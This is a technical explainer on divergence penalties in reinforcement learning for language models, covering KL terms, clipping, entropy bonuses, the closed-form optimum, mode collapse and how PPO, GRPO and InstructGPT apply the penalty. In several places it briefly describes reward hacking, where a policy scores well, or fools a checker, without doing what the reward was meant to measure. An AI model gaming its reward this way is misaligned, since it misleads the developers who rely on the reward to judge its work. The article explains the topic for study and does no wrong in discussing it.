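# Divergence penalties in reinforcement learning for language models: KL terms, entropy bonuses and when to drop them

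## What is a divergence penalty, and divergence from what?

A divergence penalty is a term in a reinforcement-learning objective that lowers a language model's score as its output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. The reference is usually a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, when it has already learned to predict text and, often, to imitate example responses. The difference is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point as it learns to produce responses that earn a high reward.

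Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a divergence penalty when they trained GPT-2 on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), taking the idea from earlier work on generating music and dialogue. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes modern practice as a small fixed penalty or, in many recipes for reasoning models, none at all. Whether a developer can drop the penalty depends partly on what else limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Two other devices, clipping and the entropy bonus, are easy to mistake for a divergence penalty.

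### The policy, its rewards and its updates

A language model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Reinforcement learning uses the word *policy* for a rule that gives probabilities to actions. For a language model the action is the next token, so the model in training, seen as this distribution over responses, is the policy.

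The reward is normally one number for a finished response. It can come from a reward model, a network trained on preferences. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to give the chosen one the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries, with the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{other}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred summary's score rises relative to the other's. Such a network is trained on only a narrow range of text, and its scores may be unreliable outside that range.

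A verifiable reward replaces the neural reward model with a check, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For mathematics, the accuracy reward compares a final answer in a fixed format with the known result. The developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the reward's designers meant to measure.

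Rewards become training through the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write as

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\hat A_t\big]$$

with the notation adapted to text. For each sampled token, the gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to change the model's weights $\theta$ so that the token becomes more likely. The advantage $\hat A_t$ scales that direction. It measures how much better the response scored than a baseline, so a response that earns 0.90 on a prompt where the policy averages 0.95 has a negative advantage, and the update makes its tokens less likely.

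Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, exists because generating samples is costly and developers want several updates from each batch. After the first update the samples are slightly out of date: they come from the sampling policy, an older copy of the one in training. Repeating the plain update on them often produced destructively large changes. PPO therefore tracks the importance ratio $r_t$, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, and maximises

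$$L(r_t,\hat A_t)=\begin{cases}\hat A_t\,\min(r_t,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A_t\ge 0\\ \hat A_t\,\max(r_t,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A_t<0\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once its ratio passes 1.2, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it once the ratio drops below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, neither limit applies, so the gradient can still correct it. PPO takes its baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the reward. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. These 2017 experiments trained small networks to control simulated bodies,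 which is very different from training language models.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in the original run), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for every token in the right responses and −1 for every token in the wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three large models in memory for PPO (the policy, the reference and the value network) and two for GRPO, which needs no value network. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, whereas PPO for language models had usually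 subtracted it from the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states an objective with the same parts for a verifier's reward of 1 or 0, and allows the penalty's coefficient to be zero, which removes the term.

### KL divergence and entropy

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

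The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities under $p$ and $q$, taken over samples from $p$. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value. Reverse KL takes the policy as $p$ and averages over the policy's samples, while forward KL takes the reference model as $p$ and averages over the reference model's samples.

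Suppose that only three tokens can come next.

| Token | Reference | Policy | log(policy/reference) | Share of reverse KL | Share of forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.470 | +0.376 | −0.235 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.693 | −0.104 | +0.208 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.386 | −0.069 | +0.277 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | **0.203** | **0.250** |

Individual rows can be negative even though the sums cannot. The two directions differ most when one model assigns a token zero probability. If the policy had moved to (0.8, 0.2, 0), reverse KL would be only 0.295 nats, because the policy never samples C and so C adds nothing to the sum. Forward KL would be infinite, because the reference still samples C a fifth of the time. Penalties in reinforcement learning normally use reverse KL, which can be estimated from the policy's own responses.

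Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

In the example, entropy falls from 1.030 nats for the reference to 0.613 nats for the policy. Three equally likely tokens would give the maximum, $\log 3$, or 1.099 nats.

A real response has many tokens, and nobody can sum over every possible text. The product form of $\pi(y\mid x)$ makes the quantity tractable in pieces, a step that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use to build a less noisy estimate. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Now average over responses from the policy. At each position, hold the preceding text fixed and average over the next token: the result is the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, exactly as in the table.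 Averaging over the preceding texts then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If every position looked like the example, a 10-token response would have a KL of about 2 nats and a 1,000-token response about 203, so a KL value is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats over 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. But the sum doesn't always grow with length. If a policy always opens with a word that the reference opens with half the time, and then continues as the reference would, its KL is $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, at any length.

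With these definitions the penalised objective is short. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the KL coefficient $\beta$ converts nats into units of reward. At $\beta=0.1$, the shift in the example costs about 0.02 of reward for each token at which it occurs.

### Three controls that are easy to confuse

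| Control | What it compares with the current policy | When that comparison point changes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty to the reference | The reference model | Never, or at occasional resets |
| Clipping or trust region | The sampling policy | With every new batch of samples |
| Entropy bonus | No other model | There is none |

The training loop in *DeepSeekMath* updates three policies at different rates. It updates the current policy one or more times on each batch, and copies it into the sampling policy at the start of each new batch. An outer loop, which also retrains the reward model, occasionally copies the current policy into the reference policy. The "fixed" reference therefore stays fixed for a long stretch, while in other recipes it stays fixed for the whole run.

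Clipping limits the size of each update but not the total drift from the reference over many updates. Suppose token A starts at its reference probability of 0.5 and clipping allows importance ratios up to 1.2. One batch can raise A's probability to 0.6, a second can raise it to 0.72, and a third needs a ratio of only 1.11 to reach 0.8. Every ratio for A stays within the permitted interval, yet A is now 1.6 times as likely as under the reference. The reference penalty has the opposite limitation, because it measures total drift but not the size of each update. At (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the penalty is 0.203 nats whether the policy got there in one update or fifty.

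The penalty can apply even when clipping has no effect, as in the original *DeepSeekMath* run, which used $\beta=0.04$. The policy made a single update per batch, so the current and sampling policies were the same model when that update was computed, and every importance ratio was 1.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Before PPO, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) maximised reward subject to a hard limit on the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the updated one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that PPO's clipping approximates this limit without TRPO's computationally heavy second-order methods. Schulman and colleagues also tried a variant with a "KL penalty", whose coefficient $\beta$ doubled or halved to keep the divergence near a target, but this penalty also measured divergence from the sampling policy and used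 no reference model. Its best setting scored 0.74 on the robotics tasks, below clipping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), meanwhile, calls the reference distribution itself a trust region. In the following sections, "trust region" always means a limit on how far one update may move the policy from the sampling policy.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its next-token distribution spread out. Schulman and colleagues list it as an optional term with its own coefficient, meant to keep the policy exploring. The bonus doesn't depend on which tokens get the probability. If the example policy is reversed to (0.05, 0.15, 0.8), its entropy is still 0.613 nats, but its reverse KL from the reference rises from 0.203 to 0.890. The two terms overlap because reverse KL contains the policy's negative entropy. Ziegler and colleagues and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* both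 say that their KL term also acts as an entropy bonus.

### Why developers add the penalty

Developers and textbooks give three reasons for keeping a model near the reference. The oldest is to limit reward hacking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, added a per-token penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a penalty to keep outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training. A second reason is to preserve the starting model's abilities, above all fluency. Amini and colleagues name fluency explicitly, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep text coherent and on topic because their labelers were judging style. The third is to keep training stable, which *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models to search the web, gives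 as the reason for the KL term in GRPO.

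## What policy does a KL-penalised objective aim for?

If the policy could be any distribution over responses, exactly one policy would maximise the penalised objective, and a short calculation finds it. Knowing this policy lets us check common claims about the penalty, such as that it preserves the variety of the reference model's answers.

### Deriving the optimum

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the derivation in full. Fix one prompt, leave it out of the notation, and write the objective as a sum over responses:

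$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, add the term $\lambda\big(1-\sum_y\pi(y)\big)$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number whose value makes the constraint hold. Then differentiate with respect to the probability of a single response and set the result to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0$$

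Rearranging gives the log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\frac{\lambda+\beta}{\beta}$$

The last fraction is the same for every response, so it only rescales the probabilities. Exponentiating both sides gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only optimal policy. The derivation needs β above 0 and rewards with an upper limit. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward.

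In the three-token example from the previous section, the reference was (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the policy was (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). At β = 0.1 that policy is optimal if token A's reward exceeds B's by 0.116 and C's by 0.186, so fairly small differences in reward can produce a large shift in probability. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy, because $Z$ absorbs it. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, since only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the formula.

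### The objective as a divergence from a target

The formula for $\pi^*$ also gives a second way to write the objective. Taking logarithms,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\log Z$$

Averaging over the policy's own responses and multiplying by β gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the target $\pi^*$. This divergence is different from the penalty, which measures how far the policy is from the reference. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity also holds when the policy must come from a restricted set, such as the distributions that one neural network can represent. The best policy in the set is then the one with the lowest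 reverse KL to $\pi^*$, though it may not closely resemble $\pi^*$.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If β = 1 and the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then $e^{r}$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Training a network towards $\pi^*$ by minimising reverse KL is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is hard to sample from directly.

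Korbak and colleagues used this reading to argue that the training recipe of the time worked because of the penalty rather than the pursuit of reward. Without the penalty, they wrote, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Methods other than reinforcement learning that minimised a divergence to a target gave comparable results. They acknowledged that their account offered little help in choosing β. It also did not explain why reward had risen roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments up to 2022. Their argument that the policy collapses onto one response is strongest when one response scores higher than all others. When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, many responses tie, and the argument does not determine which of them the policy will favour.

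### A pass/fail reward

Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reference succeed on a prompt with probability $p_0$. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the weight of every wrong answer alone, so its success rate is

$$p^*=\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

With $p_0=0.2$ the formula gives these values:

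| β | Factor on the odds of success | Optimal success rate | KL from the reference (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |
| Approaching 0 | Unbounded | Approaching 1 | Approaching 1.609 |

The last row shows the limit as β approaches 0, where the optimum approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. Sampling the reference repeatedly and discarding every wrong answer produces the same distribution. Each remaining answer becomes five times as likely, so the log-ratio is ln 5 for every sample, and the KL divergence over the whole response is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, regardless of the response's length. If the reference succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

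Perfect accuracy therefore does not require a large divergence on prompts that the reference sometimes solves. Dymetman proves that for any policy that is always correct, the KL from the reference equals $-\ln p_0$ plus the KL from the filtered model. If such a policy is 4 nats from the reference on the example prompt, filtering accounts for 1.61 of those nats, and the other 2.39 come from favouring some correct answers over others more than the reference does.

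The formula also shows why the same β can have very different effects on different prompts. A target success rate of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, the required β is infinite, because the policy does not need to change. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference succeeds.

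### Responses with equal reward

Dividing the formula for one response, $y$, by the formula for another, $y'$, removes $Z$ and leaves their relative odds, the quantity from which *Why does Reverse KL encourage mode collapse in RL?* (2026) explains the loss of diversity:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so they keep the relative odds they had under the reference for every β above 0. Suppose the reference's 20% success rate comes from two correct answers with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, which are odds of 3 to 1. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives them almost exactly 0.75 and 0.25, which are still 3 to 1. The same rule applies in reward hacking, where a response that merely fools the checker keeps its reference odds relative to the correct answers.

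At β = 0 the objective no longer determines the odds between the two answers. A policy that splits them 0.75 to 0.25 earns an expected reward of 1, as does a policy that always gives the first answer or one that always gives the second. The starting point, the samples and the optimiser then determine which policy training reaches. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) describe KL regularisation as a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*.

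In principle, even a very small β determines how the optimal policy divides probability between the two correct answers, but it penalises other divisions only slightly. If the policy collapses onto the likelier answer, its KL rises from 1.61 to 1.90 nats. The penalty for the extra 0.29 nats is equivalent to 0.029 of reward at β = 0.1, but only about 0.0003 at β = 0.001. At the smaller β, a collapsed policy therefore scores equally well if it is correct just 0.03 percentage points more often.

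### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

After training on verifiable rewards, models are often more accurate on the first attempt but solve fewer problems when allowed many attempts. Researchers measure success over multiple attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. A fall in pass@k at large k is one sign of mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few kinds of response.

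*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the closed-form optimum as proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because $\pi^*$ gives every response some probability if the reference does. This is correct but guarantees very little. At β = 0.1, if response A scores 1 point lower than response B, the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 22,026 times smaller under $\pi^*$ than under the reference. A would be unlikely to appear in any practical number of samples, even though its probability is above zero.

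GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that in reinforcement learning the target depends on the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty, which a common intuition about KL overlooks. According to that intuition, reverse KL is "mode-seeking" (it favours one cluster of good responses), while forward KL is "mass-covering" (it spreads probability across all of them). They show that with weak regularisation and equal verifiable rewards, both directions of KL tend to specify a concentrated target, so a policy that reached it exactly would still have collapsed.

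The formula for relative odds shows two ways this can happen. First, small reward differences can produce large differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and a reward model scores them 0.90 and 0.85, the first is 1.65 times as likely as the second under the optimal policy at β = 0.1, and 148 times as likely at β = 0.01. Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Second, equal rewards preserve the reference's imbalance. If one correct solution is 99 times as likely as another under the reference, it is also 99 times as likely under the optimal policy at every β above 0, and two correct samples will differ only about 2% of the time.

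Changing the direction of the KL does not remove the second problem. Repeating the Lagrange calculation with a forward KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ again takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal reward have equal denominators, so they keep their reference odds here as well. In the pass/fail example, the optimal success rates under forward KL are 0.45 at β = 1, 0.65 at β = 0.5 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. At the smallest of these values, forward KL leaves more probability on wrong answers than reverse KL does, but it doesn't spread the rest more evenly over the correct ones.

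A developer who wants equal coverage of good responses has to change the objective in some other way. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction, MARA, whose target covers all high-reward modes uniformly. The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports better diversity and performance for language models and for models that generate chemical structures. MARA worked with either forward or reverse KL, while both failed without it.

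Matrenok and colleagues offer separate support for the view that the strength of the penalty matters. They studied an objective that rewards at least one success in k attempts, and proved that its optimum is the same as that of the ordinary objective with a different coefficient for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on the prompt. With k = 4, the effective coefficient is 250 times β on a prompt where $p^*$ is 0.9, and about a third of β where $p^*$ is 0.1. Training for several attempts therefore keeps the policy close to the reference on easy prompts and lets it move further on hard ones.

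### From the optimum to a training run

These results describe the policy that maximises the objective. A training run takes a limited number of noisy steps from the reference policy and may end at a different policy. Fan notes that PPO-style methods and GRPO optimise approximations to the penalised objective, and does not claim that they attain its closed-form optimum. With a 0-or-1 reward, β = 0.04 and a reference success rate of 0.2, the optimal policy would fail about once in 18 billion attempts, a rate that a finite run is unlikely to reach.

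Sampling can cause collapse even when the objective doesn't favour it. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop in which a solution that starts slightly ahead is sampled more often, receives more reinforcement and so appears more often in the next batch. A rare solution contributes almost nothing to the gradient, because the policy hardly ever samples it. In their analysis, this concentration comes from the dynamics of optimisation, and a binary reward alone doesn't favour it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected return, and describes the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability.

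A network may also be unable to represent the target, as Dymetman shows with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences pass, and the reference succeeds about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it picks the third without access to the first. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. Its entropy eventually fell to about 0.04 nats, while the filtered model's was about 2.0.

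Language models condition on all the preceding text, so they don't have this particular limitation. But Dymetman cites proofs that some simple filters produce distributions that no ordinary token-by-token model can match. He also tried a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training it from the reference at very small β still produced collapse, because the steep early gain in success pushed it towards a single answer. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depended on the starting policy as well as the target. He presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, with no formal guarantee that it holds for large models.

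### Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties

If the problem lies partly in the path training takes, the choice of divergence could still matter for a finite run. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Choice of Divergence*, attributing the fall in pass@k largely to the field's reliance on reverse KL. Their method, DPH-RL, uses other f-divergences, a family of measures that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. According to Dymetman's summary, the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon versions significantly improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

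Forward KL is computed over samples from the reference model, which still include responses the policy has stopped producing, while reverse KL is computed over the policy's own samples, which do not. This is why dropping token C in the three-token example made forward KL infinite but left reverse KL small. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture. It is 0.092 nats for the same pair and can never exceed ln 2, so it penalises a dropped response far less than forward KL does.

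This evidence is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, because a penalty can improve how a finite run progresses even if the penalised objective's optimum is no more diverse. The explanations still conflict in places. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the collapse seen with GRPO to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour, which they say reinforces the first high-reward response found. The feedback loop described by d'Aliberti and colleagues would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

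"Forward KL" can also refer to fitting the policy to the target by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, without a penalty to the reference. Fan shows that this amounts to supervised training on the reference's responses, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The method rewards coverage of the target but can sacrifice accuracy. In Dymetman's three-token experiment, the best policy by this measure was much closer to the filtered model than the reinforcement-learning policy was, but it passed only 39% of the time.

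### A sweep of β in October 2026

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested how much diversity the ordinary penalty preserves in practice. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions and a checker that identifies which solution a response used. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They set β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and compared the results with a method of their own that stores one example of each correct solution found and keeps training on all of them equally.

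The results depended heavily on the task. In PantryPlan, where the model selects ingredients that meet nutritional targets, β = 0.3 gave a diversity of 0.931 and a pass@8 of 0.825, compared with 0.557 and 0.797 for replay. The model's diversity on this task was about 0.91 before training, so the penalty kept it close to a reference that already varied its answers. On MathIR, where the model chooses a sequence of algebraic steps, the same β gave a diversity of only 0.099 and cut pass@8 to 0.207, compared with 0.039 and 0.816 for replay. In graph colouring, none of the six coefficients matched replay's balance of correctness and diversity. On average over the three tasks where the researchers could measure the starting model's diversity, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity reduced correctness somewhat.

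The pass/fail formula may partly explain the poor MathIR result. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.3 solves it only 22% of the time, so a penalty strong enough to preserve variety can also keep the policy close to a reference that usually fails. The experiment used one small model and responses of at most 192 tokens, so the same coefficients could have different effects in a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

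## How do PPO and GRPO apply the penalty?

PPO usually adds the penalty to the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. This choice changes which tokens the penalty affects and whether clipping can remove its effect, so it partly determines how close a finite run comes to the penalised optimum.

### PPO: the penalty in the reward

PPO begins with a response of $T$ tokens from the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward model scores the finished response. The reference model then processes the same text in one forward pass, which gives its probability for each token. With $\pi(y_t)$ as shorthand for $\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, the reward at position $t$ is

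$$R_t=\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, so only the last token receives the score, while every token has its own penalty. *DeepSeekMath* writes this formula with the current policy in the numerator. But the sampling policy generates the responses, and in a note comparing the two algorithms, Zang writes the penalty as the divergence between that policy and the reference. PPO computes the log-ratios once per batch and treats them as constants, so no gradient flows through them.

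The value network supplies $V_t$, a prediction of the total reward still to come from position $t$ onwards. PPO combines the rewards and predictions through generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\big(R_{t+l}+V_{t+l+1}-V_{t+l}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier of the previous section. The prediction after the last token is zero. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the sum of the rewards from position $t$ onwards minus $V_t$. With a lower $\lambda$, the advantage depends more on the value network and less on the noisy rewards of one sample.

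Suppose every position has the same probabilities as the three-token example, and the policy produces A, C, A. The score is 1, β is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the value network predicts 0.9 at every position.

| Position | Token | Log-ratio | Reward here | Rewards from here on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.470 | −0.047 | 1.045 | +0.145 |
| 2 | C | −1.386 | +0.139 | 1.092 | +0.192 |
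| 3 | A | +0.470 | +0.953 | 0.953 | +0.053 |

Token C receives a small bonus because the policy makes it less likely than the reference does. The advantage at position 1 includes the bonus at position 2 and the penalty at position 3, so later drift can raise or lower an early token's advantage.

PPO then maximises the clipped objective:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(r_t,\hat A_t)\Big]$$

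where $L$ is the clipped term defined in the first section and $r_t=\pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the importance ratio. The reference model doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the policy only through $\hat A_t$, so when clipping removes a token's gradient, it removes the effect of the penalty along with the effect of the score.

### From melodies to InstructGPT

The penalty is older than its use with PPO. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to predict the next note in a melody, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory. Those rules were an incomplete description of good music, so the researchers wanted to keep what the network had learned from real melodies. They froze a copy of it and maximised

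$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big]/c-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each note, the reward was the music-theory score divided by $c$, plus $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus $\log\pi$. Multiplying this by $c$ gives the penalised objective of the previous sections, with $c$ as β.

Jaques and colleagues also tried leaving out the $-\log\pi$ part. The network then earned reward for notes to which the frozen copy gave high probability, and the optimal policy always picked a single note. The full log-ratio avoids this because $-\log\pi$ averages to the policy's entropy, so including it rewards varied choices. Listeners rated melodies from the full log-ratio as more pleasing than those of the original network. A version for chemistry produced a higher share of valid molecules.

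*Sequence Tutor* used variants of Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. Ziegler and colleagues kept the log-ratio but switched to PPO, and wrote the penalty for a whole response:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the sum of the per-token rewards above. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a separate network for the value function, which kept value updates from damaging the pretrained policy early in training.

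InstructGPT followed the same design, with a policy of up to 175 billion parameters and a value network of 6 billion. The developers split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and made one update on each. The policy had changed seven times before the eighth update, so importance ratios could differ from 1 even though each response was used only once.

### InstructGPT's pretraining term

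The KL penalty did not preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. After PPO, the model scored lower on several public language benchmarks, and the developers added a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the reference model, trained on human demonstrations, and $z$ is a document from GPT-3's original training data. The new term is ordinary next-token prediction, and its coefficient $\gamma$ was 27.8.

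*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares three 175-billion-parameter models. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 69.8 on the reading-comprehension test SQuADv2, the PPO model scored 52.0, and the PPO model with the pretraining term scored 69.9. On DROP, which tests reasoning over paragraphs, they scored 35.3, 27.8 and 33.3. Without worked examples, PPO lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding the pretraining term raised it only to 15.2.

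The developers also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed that term and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its default. Neither benchmark fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. The results were similar when they used the original GPT-3 as the reference instead of the fine-tuned model.

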